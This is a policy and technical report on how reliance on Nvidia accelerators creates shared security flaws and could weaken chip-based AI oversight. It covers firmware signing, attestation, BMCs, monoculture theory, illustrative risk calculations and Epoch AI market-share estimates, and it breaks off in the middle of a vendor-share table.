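# Dependence on one AI chip vendor as a risk to security and oversight

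## How AI chips are run, updated and trusted

Companies train and run advanced AI models on accelerators, chips built for the enormous amount of arithmetic this takes. The American company Nvidia designs most of the accelerators in use and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, according to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of ways to build rules into such chips. AMD, Google, Amazon, Intel and Huawei design competing chips. A buyer of Nvidia's chips also depends on Nvidia for the low-level software that starts them, the driver that connects them to a computer, and the records that show whether a chip is genuine.

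Organisations that run the same components share the same flaws, and security researchers call such a group of systems a monoculture. One flaw or bad update could harm many AI developers at once. It could also undermine the checks that governments and auditors hope to build on the same chips. Judging this risk requires knowing what runs on an AI server, who can change it, and how an outsider can tell what it is running.

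### The layers under a training job

A large training job runs on thousands of accelerators mounted in racks. One common rack, Nvidia's NVL72, holds 72 of the company's Blackwell-generation accelerators. Fast links connect the accelerators within a rack, and a second network connects the racks to each other. A third connects them to the internet and to stored data, such as saved copies of the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Operators monitor the machines through a separate management network. The table shows each level of the job, from the engineers' code down to the chips.

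| Layer | Who writes or makes it | Who can update it | What control over it gives an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Open-source projects such as PyTorch and JAX | The AI developer's engineers | The job's data, code and weights |
| Container | The developer, often starting from an image that Nvidia publishes | The developer, and the publisher of the starting image | The same, for every job that uses the image |
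| Driver | Nvidia | Whoever administers the operating system | The operating system and all work sent to the accelerator |
| Hypervisor | Cloud providers, software companies and open-source projects | The cloud operator | Every ordinary virtual machine on the server |
| Chip firmware | Nvidia | The server's administrator, with files that Nvidia has signed | How the accelerator starts and behaves |
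| Management controller | Server makers and specialist firms | The data-centre operator | The whole server, below the operating system |
| Chip and memory | Nvidia as designer; TSMC and memory makers as manufacturers | Nobody, after manufacture | Everything above |

A framework is a library of ready-made operations for building models. Engineers package it with their own code and everything else the job needs in a container, which runs the same way on any suitable server. Both frameworks and containers depend on a great deal of other people's software. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) traces the dependencies of 48 open-source projects typical of an AI system, arriving at 11,508 packages, and estimates the total at about 392 million lines of code. The paper also points out that when Nvidia patches one of its published container images, the change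 passes to every training job and deployed model that inherits from that image.

The driver runs partly in the kernel, the most privileged part of the operating system. Nvidia publishes the source code of that part, and Blackwell chips work only with the published version, but other parts of the driver remain closed. Even an update made without malicious intent can affect AI models. Cesarano and Monperrus note that a new driver that does some arithmetic slightly differently can change both the course of a training run and the output of a finished model.

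On a rented cloud server, a hypervisor divides the physical machine into virtual machines and keeps customers apart. Customers must normally trust whoever runs the hypervisor. Model weights and users' prompts sit unencrypted in the server's memory while a model is working. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026), the hypervisor, the host's operating system, another tenant or a person with physical access could read them with enough privilege.

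Firmware is software stored on a device, where it survives a loss of power. An Nvidia accelerator contains several small processors with their own firmware. One of them, the GPU System Processor, manages the rest of the chip. According to Nvidia's *GSP Firmware*, this processor's firmware comes in the same package as the driver and runs by default on every generation since Turing. Whoever updates the driver therefore updates this firmware too.

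Other firmware has to be updated separately. For one of the company's own servers, Nvidia's *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.03.2* lists more than two dozen items with their own version numbers, including parts from Broadcom, Astera Labs, Intel, Samsung, Micron and Kioxia. Updating the tray that holds the main processors takes 63 to 85 minutes, and the accelerators' tray takes another 12. Administrators download the files from Nvidia and install them over the management network or from the operating system. Nvidia's *DGX B200 Firmware Update Guide* says that some components on the newer B200 server start using their new firmware only after someone has cut the power completely. Operators lose computing time when they patch firmware, which gives them a reason to put it off.

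The baseboard management controller, or BMC, is a small separate computer on a server's main board. CISA (2023), the US civilian cybersecurity agency, describes BMCs as trusted components that work apart from the operating system and allow remote control even when the server is shut down. Administrators use them to restart machines, change settings and install firmware across thousands of servers, and an intruder who takes control of them gains the same powers. NSA (2023), the US signals intelligence agency, warned that an intruder could switch off security features, manipulate data on attached disks and spread malicious code through a network. InfoQ's *BMC Vulnerabilities Put Thousands of Servers at Risk of Hardware-Level Compromise* (2026) reports that ordinary security software may not detect the intruder because it runs above the BMC, and that reinstalling the operating system may not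 remove the intruder.

Other companies write some of this layer. The BMC firmware that Nvidia's security team examined came from American Megatrends, and Nvidia's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes it as widely used across the industry. A server with a rival's accelerator may therefore share BMC code with an Nvidia server.

The chip and its memory form the bottom layer. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) explains that an accelerator can only work on data in readable form. The model therefore has to be unencrypted in the accelerator's memory when it is used. Nobody can patch a circuit, but new firmware or a new driver can sometimes work around a fault in one. Otherwise, the owner has to accept the fault or replace the chip.

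### Signed updates and the root of trust

An attacker who could load firmware of their choice would control the accelerator, so Nvidia signs its firmware releases. It uses a private key to compute a signature for each file. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but only the holder of the private key can produce it. The chip checks the signature when it starts and does not load a file that fails.

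The code that performs the check must itself be genuine, and so must whatever checked that code. On the H100, the main accelerator of Nvidia's Hopper generation, permanent code inside the chip checks the firmware of a security processor, which then checks the firmware of the GPU System Processor. Some boards add a separate security chip that repeats the first check. Such a chain has to start from a component and a set of keys that nothing else verifies, which engineers call the root of trust.

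A valid signature shows where a file came from, but the file may still contain mistakes or malicious code. Attackers who take over a company's build system can insert their own code and have the system sign the result, a danger that Cesarano and Monperrus describe for AI software in general. Every chip that accepts the vendor's signature would accept such a release.

### How a chip proves what it is

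Confidential computing uses hardware features to protect a customer's data from the operator of the machine while the data is in use. The main processor encrypts the memory of the customer's virtual machine with keys that the hypervisor never holds. The accelerator starts in a special mode, exchanges only encrypted data with that virtual machine, and closes most of its controls to the host. When Gu and colleagues, at IBM Research and Ohio State University, read the H100's control registers from outside in this mode, 99.78 per cent of the fields returned zero, though 1,042 still gave a value. The protection slows the chips only slightly if engineers configure it well. Asad and Grunseid, whose company Confidential.ai works in this field, measured a loss of speed of about 1 to 3 per cent when running models on Blackwell chips and 10 to 13 per cent when training on eight of them. They did not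 test whether the protection holds against an attacker.

A customer still needs evidence that the distant machine is a genuine chip running in this mode, and attestation supplies it. Suppose an AI developer wants to run a secret model on an H100 in somebody else's data centre. The developer sends the weights encrypted and keeps the key on its own server. The exchange then runs roughly as follows (the details of the chip's part come from Gu and colleagues).

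1. The developer's checking program, the verifier, sends a fresh random number with a request for evidence. The reply has to include that number, so an attacker cannot pass off an old reply as a new one.
2. The chip already holds a secret identity key, which Nvidia burned into it during manufacture and which no other chip has. On starting up, the chip combines its secret with fingerprints of its firmware (short codes that change if the firmware changes) and so produces a second key for signing reports.
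3. The verifier obtains a chain of five certificates that links the report-signing key to Nvidia's root certificate. It substitutes its own copy of the root, in case a compromised driver supplied a false one, and asks an Nvidia service whether the company has revoked any of the others.
4. The chip sends a signed report with 64 records, which hold fingerprints of components such as its firmware and configuration.
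5. The verifier fetches Nvidia's signed list of correct fingerprints for that driver and firmware, and compares. A single mismatch means that the chip is not in the expected state.
6. If everything matches, the developer's server releases the key and the protected virtual machine decrypts the model.

Nvidia is responsible for nearly every step. It issued the chip's identity, controls the root certificate, reports whether a certificate has been revoked and publishes the correct values. Nvidia's *Architecture Overview* also describes a cloud service that makes the comparison for the customer and returns a signed verdict. Customers can run the comparison themselves, but they still have to use Nvidia's list. Nvidia does not support certificates from anyone else for the separate security chips on its boards.

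A match in the attestation report means that the chip is running firmware Nvidia approved, but approved firmware with an undiscovered flaw also passes. The report also leaves out some parts of the system. On servers with Nvidia's B300 chips, several customers can share the switches that connect the accelerators. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) finds that a customer on such a server cannot yet use attestation to verify the program that manages the switches or the routes it has set. Independent checking is also hard because most of the design is secret. Gu and colleagues had to piece it together from patents, published driver code and intercepted messages.

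### Flaws and the harm they do

A flaw, or vulnerability, is a weakness in design, code or set-up that someone could use to break a system's security. An exploit is a working method of doing so, and a patch is a change that fixes the flaw. Publicly known flaws usually receive an entry in the CVE catalogue, which gives each one a standard number. A flaw can remain in products after it is published. CVE-2013-4786, a weakness in a protocol for managing servers, dates from 2013, and Nvidia's team still found it in the BMC firmware it examined.

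Many entries for security flaws carry a severity score from 0 to 10. On the current scale, NIST, the US standards agency, labels scores from 7.0 to 8.9 high and scores of 9.0 or higher critical. The score measures how serious the flaw is for a system that has it, but not how many organisations run such systems, which is the most important factor when they all buy from one vendor.

Security specialists divide the resulting harm into three types, one of which is loss of confidentiality, where someone reads data they should not. For an AI developer, the most serious case is theft of a model's weights, because whoever has the weights can run the model and no later patch can undo the theft.

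Integrity fails when someone alters data or records, for example by tampering with a training run or logging work that never took place. Such changes can be very hard to detect. Two honest runs of the same training procedure end with different weights, so an auditor cannot expose tampering by repeating the run and comparing the results. Cesarano and Monperrus add that an attacker who controls the training cluster could produce a sabotaged model whose attestation records are all valid.

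Confidential computing does not protect availability, because whoever controls the host can halt a job at will. Ordinary breakdowns can also stop a job. *INTELLECT-3* (2025), a technical report on a model from Prime Intellect, describes how engineers monitored their accelerators for errors and overheating so that they could remove a failing machine before it corrupted the training run.

### The argument in four premises

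The case for treating dependence on one chip vendor as a danger runs like this:

1. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day, depends heavily on one vendor.
2. That vendor's products share flaws, because they share designs, firmware and drivers.
3. Shared flaws can make many users fail together, which engineers call a common-mode failure.
4. Oversight that trusts the same products can fail with them.

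A flaw in every accelerator of a generation may still do little harm if an attacker needs a separate way into each data centre or if operators patch in time. Oversight also need not rest on the chip alone. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways for states to check compliance with rules on AI, only one of which relies on security features inside the accelerators. The others include power sensors, interviews with staff and whistleblower programmes.

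Concentration can also make oversight easier, because a government that wants accelerators to report their location or the kind of work they are doing has fewer companies to persuade or compel. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* estimates that one such system could be in use within two to four years if a firmware update or added parts were enough. Otherwise, it would have to wait until designers built it into new chips. In either case, a dominant vendor's cooperation would cover much of the world's supply. A system delivered by firmware update would reach the chips through the same signed channel that could carry a flawed or malicious release.

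## What a monoculture is and when it makes failures coincide

Developers who buy the same chips share the chips' flaws, but they fail together only when a single cause can reach all of them. Nuclear engineers and computer-security researchers have studied this problem for decades, and their terms help distinguish cases that look alike.

### Monocultures, common causes and single points of failure

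Schneider (2008), in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, defines a monoculture as a setting where most machines use what look like the same software components for at least part of their work. The word comes from biology, where one disease can wipe out a population of identical organisms. The definition applies to each layer separately, so data centres that use accelerators from different vendors but the same BMC firmware are a monoculture only in the firmware layer.

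Safety engineers distinguish common cause failure from the narrower common mode failure. The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, defines a common cause failure as the failure of two or more components due to a single event or cause, and a common mode failure as one in which they also fail in the same way. If a firmware bug halts one developer's chips and leaks another developer's data, the two failures have a common cause but different modes. The IEC, which sets international standards for electrical equipment, notes that common causes make backup equipment less effective.

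In *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of university teaching slides, Rausand and Lundteigen divide the shared cause into a root cause and a coupling factor. The root cause is the basic fault, such as a design error. The coupling factor is whatever exposes several components to that fault, such as a shared design, software, maintenance staff or building. They also distinguish common cause failures, such as the failure of several tyres from a bad batch, from cascading failures, in which the breakdown of one component brings down the next, as in a motorway pile-up.

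A single point of failure is a component whose failure alone stops everything that relies on it. Market concentration describes how sales are divided among companies. Economists often measure it with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which is the sum of the squares of each company's percentage share of the market. A monopoly scores 10,000, two equal companies score 5,000 and ten equal companies score 1,000. *On market concentration and cybersecurity risk* (Geer, Jardine and Leverett, 2020) classifies a market scoring above 2,500 as very concentrated.

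A monoculture and a single point of failure often occur together, but either can exist without the other. For example, a hundred laboratories that own identical, unconnected servers form a monoculture without a single point of failure. An intruder who breaks into one server has to find a way into each of the others, although the same technique will work once inside. Even without an intruder, a mistake in how the firmware handles dates could stop all hundred servers on the same morning.

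If a hundred laboratories each had a different kind of server, but all installed whatever one update server sent them, the machines would not be a monoculture. The update server would still be a single point of failure, and whoever controlled it could reach every laboratory. A similar failure happened in 2016, when attackers overwhelmed Dyn, a company that helped browsers find the internet addresses of websites. Geer, Jardine and Leverett count about 69 internet companies whose services the attack disrupted, including Airbnb, Netflix and Spotify. These companies were in different businesses, but they all relied on Dyn.

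A concentrated market isn't necessarily a monoculture, since the dominant company could sell several unrelated designs. A monoculture can also exist without concentration, for example if ten small companies all build on the same flawed standard. For this reason, Fred Schneider counts any successful standard as a kind of monoculture. Nvidia's position combines all of these conditions, since many customers also depend on the same Nvidia signing keys and certificate services.

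### The 2003 report on Microsoft

In *Building Diverse Computer Systems* (1997), Forrest, Somayaji and Ackley warned that a method for breaking into one computer makes every computer with the same configuration vulnerable. They traced the idea to 1989, when observers of the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from one computer to another, noticed that it could infect only a few types of machine.

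Seven security specialists made the best-known version of the argument in *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003). The paper was published by a trade association that had criticised Microsoft during the US antitrust case against the company. It cited figures showing that Windows made up 94 per cent of the consumer operating systems sold in the United States in 2002.

Geer and his co-authors saw two ways for a computer attack to threaten a whole society. An attacker could strike a unique and indispensable target, such as the computers that handle emergency calls, or start a cascade that spreads from machine to machine. Governments and companies can protect a few unique targets by concentrating staff and money on them, but they cannot do this for millions of ordinary computers. In *Monoculture* (2003), an exchange with Dave Aucsmith, Geer compares a cascade to an epidemic because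 each compromised computer attacks others. The worms Nimda and Slammer spread quickly because nearly every computer they reached had the same weaknesses.

Organisations usually prepare for breakdowns by keeping spares. If two machines each have a 1 per cent chance of breaking down on a given day, for unrelated reasons, both will be down on about one day in ten thousand. But Geer and colleagues pointed out that this reasoning fails against a cascade, because extra machines with the same vulnerability don't help if an attack can reach them all. They proposed diversifying, as farmers do when they plant more than one crop. They wanted governments to ensure that no operating system ran on more than half of the machines in a critical industry or in government.

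They gave no calculation for the 50 per cent limit. Four years later, in acmqueue's *The Evolution of Security*, Geer cited simulations from George Mason University in which the risk of a general collapse jumped once about 40 per cent of computers were alike. This suggests that the 50 per cent limit would have been too loose even for the networks he had in mind.

The 2003 report also made a separate argument about quality. It estimated that Microsoft's operating systems had four to six times as much code as their competitors, and assumed that complexity grows with the square of the amount of code. From this it inferred, without counting flaws, that Microsoft's products would have 15 to 35 times as many. That estimate is specific to Microsoft and can't be applied to a chip company, but the argument about shared weaknesses holds for any dominant product, including a very good one.

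The problem of late patching does carry over to AI chips. Slammer exploited a flaw six months after a patch for it was released. Geer and colleagues wrote that people fall behind with patches when they lack the skill to install them or run critical systems that they cannot risk interrupting. Companies in the middle of a long training run have a similar reason to delay patches.

### Schneier's second thoughts

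Bruce Schneier, one of the seven authors, returned to the subject in 2010 in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*. He still thought monocultures were dangerous, but he found three faults in the argument he had helped to make.

Schneier thought the monoculture argument exaggerated how alike computers are. Two machines with the same operating system may have different firewalls, antivirus programs and patches. His example was the Storm worm, which by his figures infected between 1 million and 10 million of more than a billion possible victims, or at most about 1 per cent.

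The Storm figures are weak support for a good point. Infected machines were hard to count, and *The Heisenbot Uncertainty Problem*, a study of the Storm network, warns that the obvious method can give a total many times too large. Storm also spread largely through e-mails that tricked people into running it, so the number of victims depended on how many people were fooled as well as on how similar their computers were. Even a low infection rate can cause serious harm. Fisher (2004), in *Security Experts Debate Danger of Computing Monoculture*, reports a debate in which Scott Charney, Microsoft's chief security strategist, said that Slammer had measurably slowed the internet after infecting a tiny fraction of 1 per cent of the machines on it. Charney concluded that the world would need millions of operating systems, rather than two, to prevent such effects.

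Schneier also objected that diversity is expensive and requires more expertise, because a company that runs two operating systems needs staff who understand both. He judged that one system locked down by experts is far safer than two set up by people who know them less well. Aucsmith had made a similar point in 2003, using airlines as an example. They standardise because a uniform fleet is cheaper to buy, run and maintain, rather than buying as many types of aircraft as possible in case a design defect grounds one of them.

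Schneier doubted that a small amount of diversity helps much. Traditional potato farmers in South America grew hundreds of varieties, while a computer buyer can usually choose between only two or three products, and "two is little better than one". He added that mixing products can make a network less secure, because an attacker can attack the weakest component.

This last objection is strong for a single network whose machines trust each other, because an attacker who breaks into the weakest machine can use it to reach the rest. The objection is much weaker for separate companies. If one AI developer uses Nvidia's chips and another uses Google's, an intruder who breaks into the first developer's machines does not gain access to the second's. The second developer may keep running because it chose a different chip.

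### Attacks that a monoculture prevents and attacks that it makes worse

This dispute became a practical one for the US Air Force in 2007, when it planned to put virtually the same software on all its new desktop computers. Ken Birman and Fred Schneider of Cornell University brought together 18 speakers from industry and academia to discuss the security risks. The workshop classified attacks by who had introduced the weakness.

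A configuration attack exploits the way somebody set up a machine, for example by using a factory password that an administrator left on a server's management controller. A monoculture helps defend against these attacks because experts can prepare one careful configuration and apply it everywhere. In a very mixed collection of machines, somebody will almost certainly have set one up badly.

A technology attack exploits an error in a product's design or code. Every copy of the product contains the error, so these attacks do more damage in a monoculture. An attack that exploits a flaw in an accelerator's firmware or driver is one example.

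Trust attacks exploit machines that are set up to treat other machines as safe. The workshop found that diversity can make these attacks easier. Machines inside a protected network usually trust each other, and if they have different weaknesses, an attacker has more ways to get in.

The workshop advised the Air Force to go ahead. Participants believed that configuration attacks were the most common, although nobody had given them data on this. They expected intruders to turn to flaws in the standard products once the Air Force had closed off the easy configuration attacks. The Air Force would then need further defences, such as software that varies automatically from one machine to the next. *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (Birman and Schneider, 2009) also defended combining standard products with defences of this kind.

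The case against a single AI chip vendor therefore depends on technology attacks and on chips' trust in their vendor's signature. It cannot rest on carelessness by customers, which uniform equipment probably reduces because every operator can follow the same guidance. The workshop focused on trust between neighbouring machines and did not closely examine trust in signatures. If attackers could make Nvidia sign a malicious release, a greater variety of chips would limit the damage, because a rival's chips would reject Nvidia's signature.

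The workshop's participants did warn the Air Force about the related danger of running many servers on one physical machine, where an attacker who takes over the hypervisor can control every server.

### How concentration changes the risk

Geer returned to the subject in 2020 with Eric Jardine and Eireann Leverett. They treated cyber risk as the product of three quantities, all of which concentration affects: the chance that somebody attacks an organisation (threat), the chance that the attack succeeds (vulnerability), and the damage that follows (impact). If a company has a 50 per cent chance of being attacked, an attack has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding, and a successful attack would cause $1 million in damage, the expected loss is $50,000.

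A monoculture attracts attackers because they favour the largest targets. Geer, Jardine and Leverett cite a formal model of malware for personal computers, which implies that a rational attacker would have ignored Apple's operating system until it held at least a sixth of the market. Users of an unpopular system therefore get some protection, but they would lose part of it if many others started using the same system.

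The effect on vulnerability is mixed. A large company can hire better security staff than a small one, and an antivirus firm with more users sees new threats sooner. But a large target also has to withstand more attacks. Geer, Jardine and Leverett imagine an organisation that defeats 99.9 per cent of attacks. Its chance of defeating all of *n* independent attacks is 0.999 to the power *n*, which is about 63 per cent for 459 attacks and 1 per cent for about 4,600.

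They use the same arithmetic to ask when a small company should hand its security to a big provider. Suppose the company stops 75 per cent of attacks and expects to face one, while the provider stops 99.9 per cent. Moving to the provider is safer only if the provider faces no more than 287 attacks in the same period.

These figures depend heavily on the assumption that attacks are independent of each other. Real attacks resemble each other, so a defence that has stopped a technique a thousand times will probably stop it again, and defenders also learn. The calculation shows why a popular target needs a far lower failure rate than an obscure one, but it cannot predict when a particular company will fail.

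A company's size can also slow its repairs. The paper reproduces data on 300 enterprises, in which companies with more than 5,000 employees took a median of 47 days longer than companies with up to 500 to fix half of the flaws that nobody was yet exploiting. For three quarters of those flaws, the gap was 157 days. This suggests that large cloud companies may be slow to install a chip vendor's patches, but the data don't measure how quickly a dominant vendor writes them.

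The impact of a failure rises with concentration because more organisations depend on the same thing. WannaCry, a malicious program that exploited unpatched versions of Windows in May 2017, reached about 200,000 devices in more than a hundred countries over a weekend. Geer, Jardine and Leverett also report that the median cost of a security incident was $77,200 when it affected one organisation and $999,500 when it spread to several. They chose their cases because good data existed, and they acknowledge that such cases cannot show that concentration always has these effects.

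### Ten developers and two vendors

A calculation shows the benefits and limits of diversification. The numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose ten equal AI developers all use one vendor's chips, and each year there is a 2 per cent chance that a flaw disables every chip the vendor has sold. The expected loss is 10 × 0.02, or 0.2 developers a year. Since the developers all fail or all survive, the chance of losing all ten is also 2 per cent.

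If the ten developers are split evenly between two vendors, each with an independent 2 per cent risk of failing in a given year, the expected loss is (5 × 0.02) + (5 × 0.02), which is still 0.2. All ten developers are lost only if both vendors fail in the same year, and the chance of that is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04 per cent. But the chance that neither vendor fails is 0.98 × 0.98, or 96.04 per cent, so the chance of losing at least five developers is 3.96 per cent, up from 2 per cent with one vendor.

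Real vendors are unlikely to be fully independent, because they may use the same manufacturer, memory or management firmware. Suppose that a tenth of each vendor's risk comes from a shared component, which fails in 0.2 per cent of years and disables everyone. Each vendor also has a separate risk of about 1.8 per cent, so the chance of both separate failures in one year is about 0.03 per cent. The total chance of losing all ten is then about 0.23 per cent.

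| Arrangement | Expected loss per year | Chance of losing all ten | Chance of some loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vendor | 0.2 developers | 2% | 2% |
| Two independent vendors | 0.2 developers | 0.04% | 3.96% |
| Two vendors, a tenth of the risk shared | 0.2 developers | about 0.23% | about 3.8% |

Even a small overlap makes a total loss almost six times as likely as it is with independent vendors, although the risk is still far below that of a single vendor. Adding more vendors that share the same component would barely help, because its failure would still affect all of them. A third vendor would lower the chance of losing all of them only to about 0.20 per cent.

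Safety engineers call the fraction of failures that are shared the beta factor. Rausand and Lundteigen describe a standard checklist that gives values between 0.5 and 5 per cent for the logic units of safety systems, and between 1 and 10 per cent for sensors and similar parts. A beta factor of one tenth is therefore at the top of the usual range. But these values are for industrial equipment that fails by accident. They may be too low for chips, because an attacker would look for the part that two vendors have in common.

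The split between the vendors also matters, because a second vendor with only one customer provides little protection. If nine developers use one vendor and the tenth uses the other, the chance of losing all ten is still 0.04 per cent, but the chance of losing at least nine is 2 per cent.

The second vendor may also be less secure than the first, as Schneier's argument about expertise suggests. If its yearly risk is 6 per cent and the first vendor's stays at 2 per cent, an even split doubles the expected loss to 0.4 developers. The chance of losing all ten is 0.12 per cent, still far below the 2 per cent with one vendor. Whether the split is worthwhile depends on how much harm a total loss would do.

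Schneier's point about differences between computers also changes the result, because the calculation assumes that a flaw disables every customer of the vendor. If each of the ten developers in the single-vendor case had an independent 10 per cent chance of escaping through better isolation or an earlier patch, the chance of losing all of them would fall from 2 per cent to about 0.7 per cent. With a 50 per cent chance of escape, it would fall to about 0.002 per cent. Good local defences can reduce this risk as much as a second vendor, provided the defences do not themselves fail for the same reason.

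### When a rare total loss matters more than the average

An insurer that covers thousands of unrelated small losses can focus on the average loss. In acmqueue, Geer describes a harder choice between a likely loss that people can tolerate and an unlikely one that they cannot. Diversification replaces the unlikely, intolerable loss with the likely, tolerable one, which makes sense when losing everything is more than ten times as bad as losing a tenth.

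That is often true when the problem is an interruption. If five of the ten AI developers stop working, hospitals and companies may be able to move their most urgent work to the other five. If all ten stop, nobody has spare capacity. Suppose, for illustration, that the harm grows with the square of the number of developers lost. Losing five then counts as 25 units and losing ten as 100. The expected harm is 2 units a year with one vendor and 1.02 with two independent vendors, although the average number of developers lost is the same in both cases.

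Adding a second vendor can make AI services more dependable but model weights easier to steal. A spy who wants the weights of one leading model may need to succeed only once. In that case, the risk depends on the chance that at least one target is vulnerable, which rises from 2 to 3.96 per cent when a second vendor enters the market.

### Whether AI chips can suffer a worm

Most early writing about monocultures was about worms on the open internet. Freedom to Tinker (2004), a technology-policy blog, gave two reasons why common products suffer more from malicious software. Common products are more attractive to attackers, and an infection spreads faster among them because each machine it tries to infect is likely to be vulnerable. The first reason applies fully to a dominant maker of AI chips, because attackers can use one flaw against many valuable targets.

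The second reason applies much less to data-centre accelerators, because they do not normally accept connections from the internet. An attacker has to reach them through something else, such as a stolen password, a flaw in the host server or a rented account with a cloud provider. Taking over an accelerator in one company's data centre does not open a path to another company's, so the cascade that worried Geer in 2003, in which compromised machines attack others, cannot spread from company to company.

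Large AI data centres look more like the other danger in Geer and colleagues' report, the small number of valuable targets that a society can identify and defend. This is partly reassuring, because professional staff run these sites and have the money for strong protection. However, an attacker with only ten targets does not need a worm, and a well-funded intelligence service could break into each site separately using the same chip flaw. Each break-in would take further resources, and the other sites could patch the flaw if the first victim noticed the attack and reported it.

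An attack closer to a worm is possible within one operator's network, because the management controllers of thousands of servers may be connected to each other. If several AI developers rent machines from the same cloud company, the number of separate operators matters more than the number of developers. To limit this kind of spread, Geer, Jardine and Leverett recommend deliberate gaps, like firebreaks, between the most critical systems.

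Some failures hit many machines without spreading from one to another. A vendor can send the same faulty update to every customer, as the security company CrowdStrike did in 2024. Many operators can also shut down their machines at once to patch a newly discovered serious flaw, even if nobody has attacked them. Aucsmith's airline is a better comparison here than an epidemic, since a design defect can ground every aircraft of one type at once.

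The ten-developer calculation probably overstates the chance that break-ins would disable every customer, because each site has its own defences and chance to react. It is most accurate for a bad release that every customer installs at about the same time. Operators can reduce that risk by testing each release on a few machines first, but this will not expose a fault that appears only months later.

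## How much frontier AI depends on one chip vendor

The case against relying on one vendor begins with the claim that frontier AI runs mostly on Nvidia's chips. Chip companies rarely publish how many accelerators they sell, so the best public figures are estimates from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing power. Its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts Nvidia's sales up to the end of 2025 at the equivalent of more than 13 million H100s, and its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the total for all leading vendors at roughly 20 million. Nvidia's share was therefore about 65 per cent, and Google came second with about 18 per cent. Many people put Nvidia's share at 80 to 95 per cent, mostly because they count something else.

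### How Epoch counts chips

To add up the computing power of different chips, Epoch converts them into H100 equivalents. It divides each chip's theoretical maximum number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion. As Epoch acknowledges, this ignores differences in memory and software, so two fleets with the same total may do different amounts of useful work.

Epoch estimates how many chips Nvidia has sold by splitting the company's reported revenue among chip models, using remarks to investors, and dividing by estimated prices. It can check the result against a statement by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell accelerators outside China by October 2025. Epoch's estimates are 4.3 million for Hopper, which is close, and 2.54 million for the newer Blackwell, which is about 15 per cent too low.

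Google does not disclose how many TPUs, its own accelerators, it has made. It designs them with Broadcom, an American chip company that also places the orders with TSMC. Epoch estimates the number of TPUs by dividing its estimate of what Google pays Broadcom by a price per chip based on manufacturing costs. Its 90 per cent range for Google's TPUs at the end of 2025 is about 3.1 million to 4.5 million H100 equivalents.

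Epoch has revised its estimates a good deal, but none of the corrections comes close to removing Nvidia's lead. In early 2026 it raised its figure for the computing power of TPUs by 36 per cent, then cut its count of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million after Amazon published a number. In April it removed about 1 million H100 equivalents that it had counted by mistake, around 5 per cent of the total.

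Epoch's data start with Nvidia at 100 per cent in early 2022, which makes the later fall look steeper than it was. Epoch's table of chip production contains only Nvidia chips until late 2022, when Google's TPUs first appear, although Google already had its own chips before then. It has no figures for AMD, Amazon or Huawei before 2024. The same table implies that Nvidia supplied about 61 per cent of new computing power in the third quarter of 2024, or about 63 per cent after the correction for Trainium2. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* puts Nvidia's share at 65.5 per cent in the last quarter of 2025, so it was no lower then than in the third quarter of 2024.

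### Where the figures of 80 to 95 per cent come from

Peddie reports in *AI processor sales are moving all the needles* that one firm holds 95 per cent of a market with 108 makers of AI processors. Google alone supplies about a fifth of computing power as Epoch measures it, so Peddie's figure must be a share of something else.

Counts of GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of accelerator that Nvidia and AMD make) exclude Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips by definition. Counts of chips for sale on the open market also exclude them, because until recently Google and Amazon kept the chips in their own data centres and only rented out time on them.

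Measuring by revenue makes Nvidia's share look larger because its chips cost more. Epoch estimates that Google pays about $12,000 for its seventh-generation TPU, while Nvidia earns $33,000 to $42,000 for each accelerator in a GB200 system. Yet the two chips are close in raw speed. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) lists 4,614 trillion 8-bit operations a second for the TPU and about 5,000 trillion for Nvidia's Blackwell.

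Nvidia took in $111 billion for AI computing hardware and related services between February and October 2025. Google spent $12 billion to $13 billion on TPUs in all of 2025, and Amazon spent around $4.4 billion on Trainium2 chips. Nvidia's nine-month figure is roughly 86 per cent of the three companies' total.

Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) projects that Nvidia will account for a similar share, about 91 per cent, of the chips named in AI papers in 2026. But the largest developers publish little of their best work, and Google's TPUs barely appear in this measure.

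The next table compares these ways of counting. Its two open-market figures come from removing vendors from Voronoi's totals.

| Measure | Nvidia's share |
|---|---|
| Computing power of leading AI chips sold up to the end of 2025 | about 65% |
| Computing power shipped in the last quarter of 2025 | 65.5% |
| The same quarter, without Google and Amazon | 89% |
| The same quarter, without Google, Amazon and Huawei | 93% |
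| Spending on Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips in 2025 | about 86% |
| Chips named in AI research papers, projected for 2026 | about 91% |

Computing power is the best of these measures for judging the risk of a common-mode failure, because it shows how much AI work a flaw in one vendor's products could stop. The open-market figures matter to a developer that has no chips of its own and has to buy them from another company.

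### The effective number of vendors

Economists summarise such shares with the effective number of vendors, which is one divided by the sum of the squared shares. This number is four when four vendors have equal shares, and close to one when one of them has nearly all the sales.

At the end of 2025, Nvidia had 65 per cent of the computing power sold and Google had 18 per cent. If AMD, Amazon and Huawei split the remaining 17 per cent evenly, the squares of the five shares add up to about 0.465, and the effective number of vendors, which is one divided by that sum, is about 2.2. Across Epoch's range for Google's total, the effective number varies only from about 2.1 to 2.2.

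Voronoi's figures for the last quarter of 2025 allow the same calculation without a guess about the smaller vendors.

| Vendor | H100 equivalents shipped | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | 65.6% | 0.430 |
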